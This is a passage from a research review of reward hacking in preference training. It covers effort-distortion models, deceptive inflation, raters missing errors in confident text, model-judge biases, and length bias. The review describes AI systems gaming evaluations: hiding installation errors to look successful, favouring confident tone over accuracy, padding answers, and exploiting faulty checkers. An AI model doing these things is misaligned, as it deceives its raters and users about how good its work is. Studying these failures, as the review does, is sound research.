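Economists who study consumer goods have a reason to doubt that raters could always judge advice if they had more time or saw how it turned out. Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can judge before buying from those that become clear only with use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which ordinary use does not reveal and which the buyer can assess only with further, costly information. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Darby and Karni's typical example was repair work. Similarly, a patient who recovers after having an appendix removed still doesn't know whether it was diseased.

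The ibuprofen answers have all three kinds of quality. A user can count the words immediately and find out within days whether the knee feels better. Kidney strain may go unnoticed for much longer, and even users who come to no harm cannot tell whether the advice was safe or they were lucky. If users rated the answers a week later, they could therefore take the knee into account, but they would still know little about the risk to their kidneys.

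Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model customers who lack the expertise to assess a service before or after buying it, and prove that such a market has no equilibrium free of fraud. Unlike the suppliers in their model, who choose to cheat, a language model can mislead raters without intending to, because training favours whatever answers score well.

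### Wang and Huang's effort budget

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to language models. They describe an answer by a list of $N$ qualities, $q_1, \dots, q_N$, and assume that the evaluation covers only the first $K$. The language model divides a budget $B$ of effort among the qualities, and effort $e_i$ produces an amount $g_i(e_i)$ of quality $i$, with diminishing returns. The answer's true worth is $\sum_i w_i q_i$. The language model behaves as if it were solving a different problem:

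$$\max_{e \ge 0}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \le B, \qquad \tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & i \le K \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & i > K \end{cases}$$

The reward weight $r_i$ is the credit the evaluation gives to quality $i$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely behaviour follows the evaluation instead of true worth. Wang and Huang define the distortion index as $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$ and propose that developers calculate it before releasing a model, to predict which qualities the model will overdo and which it will neglect.

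For example, suppose output is the square root of effort, the effort budget is 3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Clarity, correct arithmetic and a warning about other drugs each have a true weight of 1. Raters give clarity a reward weight of 2 and arithmetic a weight of 1.2, and they never notice whether the answer includes the warning. At the best split, a little more effort brings the same return on every quality. Because output is the square root of effort, the effort spent on each quality is then proportional to $\tilde w_i^2$.

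| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Correct arithmetic | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Warning about other drugs | None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Effort on the warning falls four fifths below its ideal level, as Wang and Huang predict. The answer's true value falls only from 3 to about 2.79, because the gain in clarity makes up for much of the loss.

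The result for arithmetic contradicts their Corollary 1(b), according to which a scored quality gets more than its ideal effort whenever its reward weight exceeds its true weight. Arithmetic has a reward weight of 1.2 and a true weight of 1, but it still gets slightly less than its ideal effort. This happens because the qualities share one effort budget, and raters over-reward clarity even more, which draws effort away from arithmetic. In this case a quality gets more than its ideal effort only if its distortion index exceeds about 1.11, a threshold that depends on the weights of all the qualities.

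The corollary can also err in the opposite direction. If clarity and arithmetic both had a reward weight of 0.9, it would predict too little effort on each, but each would get 1.32 because the warning would still earn no reward. Wang and Huang's proof ranks qualities against one another when their true weights are equal, but it does not compare each quality with its own ideal. A developer who measured only one feature's reward weight therefore could not tell whether training would push that feature above or below its ideal level.

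Their model also assumes that every quality has some true worth, which excludes cues that only persuade. A confident tone that adds nothing to an answer has a true weight of 0, so calculating its distortion index would require dividing by zero. The effort problem can still be solved. Suppose accuracy and the warning each have a true weight of 1 and tone has a true weight of 0, while raters give tone a reward weight of 1 and the warning a reward weight of 0. The budget, $\lambda$ and the square roots stay as before.

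| | Ideal effort | Raters fully credit accuracy (weight 1) | Raters barely credit accuracy (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Confident tone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Warning | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

When accuracy becomes harder to check, tone gets more effort even though its reward has not changed, which is the pattern in the comparison claim. The warning also regains some effort, because accuracy competes with it less. But the table compares behaviour with an ideal, whereas the share and comparison claims concern the change from a base policy. A base policy does not start with the ideal split of effort, so training can improve a quality and still leave it short of the ideal.

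Wang and Huang say that their result holds for any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the quality it assesses. They count a single overall score as one dimension, whatever went into it. But using a single score is not enough to prove distortion. If a pharmacist weighed every quality of an answer correctly and reported one grade, maximizing that grade would produce the ideal answer. Distortion occurs only if the score ignores some qualities or weighs them wrongly, which depends on the raters and reward models.

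*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes its own version of Wang and Huang's distortion index. The library tests how strongly the reward model separates good from bad examples of each quality and reports high distortion where the separation is weak. In Wang and Huang's definition, a high index means too much reward, so the two scales run in opposite directions. The library's version can identify neglected qualities, but it would give a low distortion score to a cue that the reward model credits heavily.

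### Objectives that leave something out

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium*, an unscored quality still gets some effort because the language model partly follows true worth. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked what happens when an optimizer fully optimizes an incomplete objective. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation website care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but optimize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The site's worth is the sum of the four amounts. The squares of these amounts can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the finite screen space.

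Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total worth of 16. Moving resources toward revenue and engagement raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, and then lowers it. If diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, the process ends with both at zero, revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, and a total of about 14.1, less than at the start.

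Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. They note that this need not be bad, since the lowest value may be tolerable. To prove the stronger result that worth eventually drops below any chosen level, they need two more conditions: any sufficiently large change must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

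Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. One is to hold the missing attributes constant. The KL penalty does this crudely, because it protects no particular property. Another is to revise the objective at regular intervals, which resembles collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes. They prove that small steps make people better off if the objective always covers the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources used, and if the optimizer wastes no resources. But the person in their model can see the whole state of the world when revising the objective. If raters don't notice that warnings are disappearing, they have no reason to start rewarding warnings.

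### Does training have a fixed budget?

Both models assume that doing more of one thing eventually means doing less of another. This is plainly true of a teacher's working day. Wang and Huang argue that it holds for language models because all computation is finite, but improving one quality doesn't always take computation away from another. For example, replacing "completely safe" with "usually safe" adds no words. One training update can also improve several qualities at once, such as when the model learns a fact that makes its answers both more accurate and more useful.

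Wang and Huang concede that if effort on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, the distortion shrinks but does not vanish as long as the correlation is imperfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher is a more serious difficulty for them. When work on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, a bonus for basic skills leads the teacher to do more of both, even though teaching thinking is not measured.

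Experiments that train on two objectives give mixed evidence. *ORPG* (2026) trained for usefulness and harmlessness together and compared the directions in which each objective pushed the model's parameters. In all four versions of the method, the two directions agreed on average through most of training, so a small step toward one objective usually helped the other. Both rewards rose, but in the full method, conflicts appeared late in training.

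*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports much more conflict. Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness scored the same answers, which came from a model trained for neither objective. On two dialogue datasets, the rank correlation was about −0.65, and the reward models agreed on only 26% of pairs. On summaries, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. Selecting the most helpful dialogue answers would usually have meant selecting less harmless ones.

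The two results are compatible, because a model can learn to write answers that do well on both counts even if few of its existing answers do. The training method also affects the trade-off. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which tested training for both the quality and faithfulness of summaries, the comparison methods tended to improve the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense. A method designed to find updates that help both objectives improved both. Some of the trade-off therefore came from how the comparison methods updated the model, not from a fixed limit.

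All three studies rewarded both objectives, so none shows what happens to a property that no one scores. The theories disagree about this. With a fixed effort budget, an unscored property gets worse whenever more effort goes to the scored ones. Under the covariance result, an unscored property unrelated to the score does not change, however strong the optimization. Fixing the KL distance doesn't alter this, because only the scored features trade off against each other.

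Some answers do have a real budget of space. In an 80-word answer, advice about food and a full glass of water leaves less room for a warning about diuretics. Researchers could test the budget theory by training models with and without a tight word limit and counting warnings that raters never look for. If the warnings disappeared only under the limit, the likely cause would be a lack of space. If they disappeared equally in both conditions, a correlation with something raters reward would be a better explanation.

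### Raters who see only part of the work

Training can favour misleading behaviour even without a budget. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only some of what a model did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. The researchers had in mind assistants that browse the web or run software in the background. Wang and Huang argue that such tools make evaluation much harder, because every pair of tools can interact. If all pairs do, ten tools create at least 55 things to get right and twenty create at least 210. This count treats trivial and dangerous interactions alike, but the amount of work a rater would have to inspect clearly grows quickly.

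In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics software and the rater reads only a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then has to find the fault, while not trying is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure rates that log −1.2. Hiding the error therefore improves the rating from −5 to −1.2 while making the user worse off. It improves the rating unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above about 83%.

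Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes raters overestimate its work more than a reference policy does, and it gets a better rating. They call the opposite problem overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the user finds annoying. Suppose success is worth 4 and the detailed log subtracts 1. If the rater believes that a log with no message means success less than 75% of the time, the detailed log gets the higher rating, although the user would have been better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

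They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if training on partial observations leads to a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the best rating. The core of the proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value that raters infer on average. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which they overestimate its work and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

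$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The policy with the best rating has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either raters overestimate its work by more (deceptive inflation), or the policy gives up true value in ways that make raters underestimate its work by less (overjustification). Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO.

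The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, complete optimization and observations without random noise, and it does not estimate the size of either effect. Like Wang and Huang's result, it compares the trained policy with the best possible policy, not the base policy. It does show that unhelpful length can consist of true, informative text. A rater who distrusts short answers may reward a display of thoroughness, and a search for false or empty padding would not detect the problem.

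Both failures depend on what raters believe about the work they cannot see. If a rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, the average gap between apparent and true value would be zero. In four small simulated settings, Lang and colleagues tried to correct for imperfect beliefs by giving the training method the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Standard training never found the best action, while the corrected method found it in three settings, once by luck. In the remaining setting, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the user minded the suppression. With human raters, developers would also have to find out what the raters believe, which can vary from person to person.

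## What errors do raters miss, and what sways them?

The models in the previous section assume that raters overlook some qualities of an answer and give others too much credit. Researchers can check this without training a model, by comparing raters' verdicts with known answers or with the verdicts of better-informed people.

### What lowers an overall score

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were existing reference texts. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. People who had just looked for errors gave overall scores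 that followed those errors more closely, so it mattered that the groups were separate.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors and dropped the weakest predictors. Six of the ten error types remained, and each lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request (for example, a summary that changes what the article said) lowered it much less. The four dropped types each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result doesn't mean that raters would tolerate a harmful answer.

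Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they cared little about them or because they missed them. The regression can't separate these explanations, since crowdworkers also supplied the error labels. When several people labelled the same text, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect. Noisy labels make a regression underestimate the importance of what they are meant to measure, which could explain part of the low weight.

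Some pairs included a text written for a different request, as an attention check. Raters scored it below the other text more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these misplaced texts as false and self-contradictory more often, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression that influences every later judgement. If so, tone can still affect accuracy scores even when raters score accuracy separately.

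### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 texts through instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unsure. Two more varied the complexity of the language. Tone might also change how many errors a text really contained, so the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves and used their own labels as the "expert" standard. With refusals excluded, the two sets of labels gave opposite rankings:

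| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious texts had the fewest factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they had the most. Crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

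In the earlier example, an error lowered an answer's score by 2 points if raters noticed it. If the share of errors that raters notice falls from 57% to 9%, the average penalty for an error falls from about 1.1 points to 0.2. Even if raters did not care about tone, a confident tone would then raise an inaccurate answer's score by almost a full point, while leaving an accurate answer's score unchanged.

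Crowdworkers also missed repetition in assertive texts, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. With no hidden instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. Anyone can check for repetition by rereading, so when a text reads smoothly, raters may not check even what they could easily confirm.

The researchers labelled only about 60 texts per instruction, so each error rate is based on roughly 6 to 14 faulty texts. They had also written the instructions and knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

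Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by using hundreds of exam and trivia questions with known answers. Their 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They could not look anything up, and most had no special knowledge of the subject. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now several generations old.

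The researchers showed 179 of the participants explanations that varied in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in length (long, short or no reasoning). Participants trusted an answer more when the model sounded sure and when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, participants who read long explanations would have trusted the right one more 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the statement of confidence and 50% for guessing.

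Confident wording misleads people only to the extent that it is out of line with accuracy, and it can help them judge answers when it reflects the model's actual confidence. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers about 75% of the time by the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched those probabilities, participants were better at telling which answers were right.

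Raters may also like assertive text for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, but they caution that the direction is unclear, because good answers may sound more assertive. Texts written under their hidden instruction to be cautious received the lowest scores, which is some evidence that tone affects ratings. However, that instruction changed more than tone, since it also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

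The researchers offer one comparison as preliminary evidence of an effect on training. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a model from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Llama 2 had been trained with RLHF on its own outputs, while Command had been fine-tuned on preference scores but not with RLHF. The comparison is weak evidence about preference training in general, because both models had learned from human preferences and they differed in size and training data.

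### Which rater errors can steer training?

Random errors only weaken the signal from raters. If a fifth of all labels flip at random, an answer with a true one-point lead under the Bradley-Terry model appears to lead by 0.57 points. Combining several raters' judgements reduces the effect of these errors. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%.

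When raters share an error, collecting more judgements can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If a confident tone leads each rater to pick the worse answer 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 98% of the time. The reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and more data from similar raters will reinforce this.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model can tolerate many random errors in its training labels. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models recognize the better answer, was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomized and still 72% with three quarters randomized. With every label random, it fell to 53%, close to chance. Systematic shifts in how raters used the scale made almost no difference.

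A systematic rater error can steer training only if it favours something the model can control. For example, in an experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), crowdworkers judging model answers tended to favour whichever answer appeared first. A model can't control where its answer appears, so if developers shuffle the order, this bias acts as noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic checkers, reaches the same conclusion about systematic errors that the model can't turn into reward. Noise still harms training, though. In one study the review covers, training with judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

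The strength of a bias also matters. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on tasks graded by automatic checkers with deliberate faults. One checker wrongly accepted answers that used the word "Certainly", and training with it stalled at a mediocre level. Another fault, triggered by the word "python", made training collapse when the fault worked every time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was slow but partly recovered, and at 50% the model no longer exploited it. This is somewhat reassuring, because human raters seldom reward a cue every time. But correct answers in these tasks could still earn a dependable reward, which raters who miss most factual errors don't provide.

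Real preference data contains many errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, which made up 25% of a well-known dialogue dataset and 20% of a summarization dataset. Models trained on the reversed labels improved more than models trained on the originals, so the reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced. The experiment does not show how many of the wrong labels were random and how many shared a cause.

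Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that even raters' inconsistency is biased in one direction rather than random. They examined cases where the same person rated identical or very similar material more than once. One annotator gave a model's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 out of 100, and gave an equivalent request in different technical language a 0. Among 281 judgements on equivalent requests, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

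The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the unstable ratings make the data more permissive. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings may partly cause the apparent consistency. The reversals also don't show which verdict was right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. The wording effects are more relevant to training, because a language model controls its own wording.

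### Do expertise, time and sources help?

Better-qualified raters are better at rejecting answers with obvious factual errors. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of its answers to 40 general questions, including some with deliberate factual errors, and edited the results by hand. One faulty answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The raters were 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries. The second group were careful readers but not specialists in the subjects. According to the ratings, crowdworkers would prefer a correct answer to an equally long one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the better-qualified group. When the correct answer was half as long, crowdworkers leaned toward the wrong one, while the better-qualified group still chose the correct one 69% of the time. The better-qualified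 group made only 200 comparisons, so its figures are rough.

Experts and non-experts also give different reasons for their choices. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with degrees and work experience in seven fields to compare pairs of long answers. The researchers read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from WebGPT's non-expert raters. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and completeness 12 times, compared with 20 and 6 for non-experts. Non-experts more often mentioned conciseness and specific detail. Completeness matters here because raters can notice an omission only if they know what should have been included. However, the two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any criterion.

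Even so, experts miss many errors when the material is difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports that language models had written on the specialists' own topics. The specialists had all published in the area, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. They reported high confidence but judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly. Since 120 of those claims contained a planted error, the specialists must have accepted more than a quarter of the false claims, even if they wrongly rejected every true one. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, which a later section examines.

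Programmers also miss errors, even when they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), 12 programmers had 20 minutes to compare answers from ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) with answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They could search the web and test the code, and they finished about five questions on average. They failed to recognize wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. Seven of them blamed ChatGPT's thorough, well-reasoned explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but they could easily have missed one with only 12 participants. Still, the programmers rated the human answers as more correct and preferred them 65% of the time.

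Four minutes per question is more than many raters spend, but it's unclear whether more time would help much. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (0.099) between how long people spent checking a claim and whether they judged it correctly. But people spend longer on harder claims, which could hide a benefit from extra time. The experts in the study by Xu and colleagues took 15 to 30 minutes per question and still often disagreed, largely because they valued accuracy, completeness and clarity differently. Extra time can help raters find errors, but it can't resolve disagreements about how much those errors matter.

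Raters who have access to sources may not use them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests that a typical pair took only about three minutes. Raters also miss errors in summaries, which should be easier to check because the rater has the original text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources and found errors in 128. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers then checked the suggestions themselves.

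Citations can sway people even when they don't support the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes on answers from models that search the web. Users were more likely to choose an answer when its citations supported the claims beside them, but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an effect (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A citation helps users check a claim only if they open the link. Sources were more helpful in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), where people had to decide whether to rely on a single answer. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

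Raters do better when the two answers look alike. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of similar model-written answers to the same question, with one to three wrong names, dates or numbers planted in one answer of each pair. Annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the others, or about 63% of all pairs. They missed many errors, but their mistakes were probably closer to random, because the answers were so close in style that annotators had little reason to prefer the wrong one.

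### Do model judges share these errors?

Much preference data now comes from language models acting as raters. They read quickly and know more facts than most crowdworkers, which should help them catch errors. Wu and Aji also gave their comparisons to GPT-4 and Claude-1. The table converts the ratings from all four kinds of judge into the expected chance of preferring the truthful answer, counting a tie as half:

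| Truthful answer compared with | Crowdworkers | Better-qualified raters | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long answer, several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Answer twice as long, several minor factual errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| Equally long answer in better English, several major factual errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

Both models were much better than crowdworkers at recognizing major errors when the answers were otherwise alike. But they preferred longer answers with minor errors to short correct ones, and fluent false statements to true ones in clumsy English. GPT-4's explanations show that it sometimes noticed the factual errors and still chose the longer answer. Better fact-checking therefore helps a rater notice errors but doesn't make the rater give them enough weight.

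These are old models, but more recent work describes similar weaknesses. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), several language models graded job interview answers, and all of them scored confident answers higher than hedged ones, with averages of 3.28 and 2.61. Three methods for correcting the bias reduced the average gap, though some models remained biased or became more so. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both model judges and people, and model judges favoured long answers even more than people did.

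Model judges differ in some of their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four of them on answers to research questions. All four favoured answers with more varied citations more strongly than human raters did. Gemma and Qwen also strongly preferred longer answers, while the reward model Skywork tended to choose answers with fewer citations. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change which cues training rewards.

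Combining several model judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other far more than either agreed with people (0.51 against 0.09 to 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement). Some of that agreement reflects their better factual knowledge, but some must come from their shared preference for length and good grammar.

Comparing answers side by side, as in preference data, can also make it harder for model judges to spot false ones. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 1,001 pairs of science questions and answers in which experts had marked the errors. GPT-4o scored 0.67 at detecting false answers when it judged answers one at a time and 0.53 when it compared two side by side. When the models tried to locate the exact error, 61% of their wrong choices were unrelated in meaning to the real mistake,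 and larger models had the same problem. A model judge can therefore reject a false answer for a reason that has nothing to do with its error.

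## How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

Human raters and model judges often favour longer answers. Length is easy to count, so researchers have measured its share of the reward gain directly. Singhal and colleagues did this with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets, training the models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

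The WebGPT dataset contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both replies, and nobody compared them. The model received an added instruction, such as "generate unhelpful outputs", for the reply that would count as rejected.

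Answers grew longer on all three. To find out how much of the reward gain went with that growth, the researchers compared scores before and after training within the 20-token bands described earlier:

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 59 → 94 | 203 → 257 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
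| Share of the gain independent of length | 2% | 27% | 53% |
| The same share with a heavier KL penalty | 15% | 19% | 57% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came with the move to longer answers. On Stack, less than half did.

### What the calculation counts as length

Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the shares of answers that fall in band $b$ before and after training, and let $r_b$ and $r'_b$ be their average scores. The total gain then splits exactly into two sums:

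$$\sum_b (q_b r'_b - p_b r_b) = \sum_b \frac{p_b+q_b}{2}\,(r'_b - r_b) \;+\; \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\frac{r_b + r'_b}{2}$$

The first sum on the right side of the equation is the gain within length bands, and the second is the gain from moving to different lengths. WebGPT answers more than doubled in length, so the 2% depends on the few bands that contain answers from both models. The heavier KL penalty made the two models' answer lengths overlap more, but it also cut the total gain from 0.82 to 0.20.

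The share of the gain attributed to length also includes the effect of any useful content in the longer answers. If every 20 tokens held one useful fact and the reward model counted only facts, answers of similar length would get about the same score, and the analysis would attribute the whole improvement to length.

This argument doesn't apply to qualities that are independent of length. For example, if the reward model had given higher scores to accurate answers, and accuracy did not depend on length, training should have made accurate answers more common within each length band too. The tiny gain within bands on WebGPT suggests that the reward model detected little of such qualities, or that the language model could not improve them.

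Two sample answers from WebGPT moved to a longer length band after training, but only one improved. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the model first chose paper and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and added a long explanation. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it first gave one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it listed several more reasons and concluded that staying put was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

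### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

On WebGPT the target $L$ was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens scored 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5, whatever they said. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. As a further check, the researchers took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with the average length in tokens:

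| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight, no training | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The length rule did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may favour long answers too, which would help explain this result. But length alone did not determine the judges' choices. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers sampled without this training were longer than those from training on the length rule, and they won only about half the time. Dropping the KL penalty also produced longer answers that did worse.

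Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers with description instead. If they are right, a reward for length can also improve content, because the two are correlated. That makes the result less damning for the trained models than for the reward models. On WebGPT, the learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length rule did, with a win rate two points higher.

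### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues changed the PPO stage to try to keep answers short. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, but the answers won only 45% of comparisons against those from standard training. Rescaling the rewards cut the average to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49%, so the extra hundred tokens made almost no difference to the simulated judges' choices. Penalizing length worked only on RLCD. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training. In every successful run, answers still ended up longer than before training, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO.

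The reward models were the main source of the bias toward length. The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

To remove the imbalance, the researchers discarded comparisons until longer answers won as often as shorter ones. The results differed widely:

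| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy before balancing | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 73.1% | 61.9% |
| Correlation with length before balancing | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.09 |

The reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data was barely more accurate than chance. Some loss of accuracy was expected, because balancing discards data and removes the shortcut of choosing the longer answer, which was right 56% of the time. Even so, the reward model seems to have learned little from these comparisons apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length, so having equal numbers of long and short preferred answers does not guarantee a reward model that ignores length.

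Stack had the best outcome. Training with its balanced reward model shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the shorter answers beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. The forum votes therefore contained information about quality that a reward model could learn once length was controlled for.

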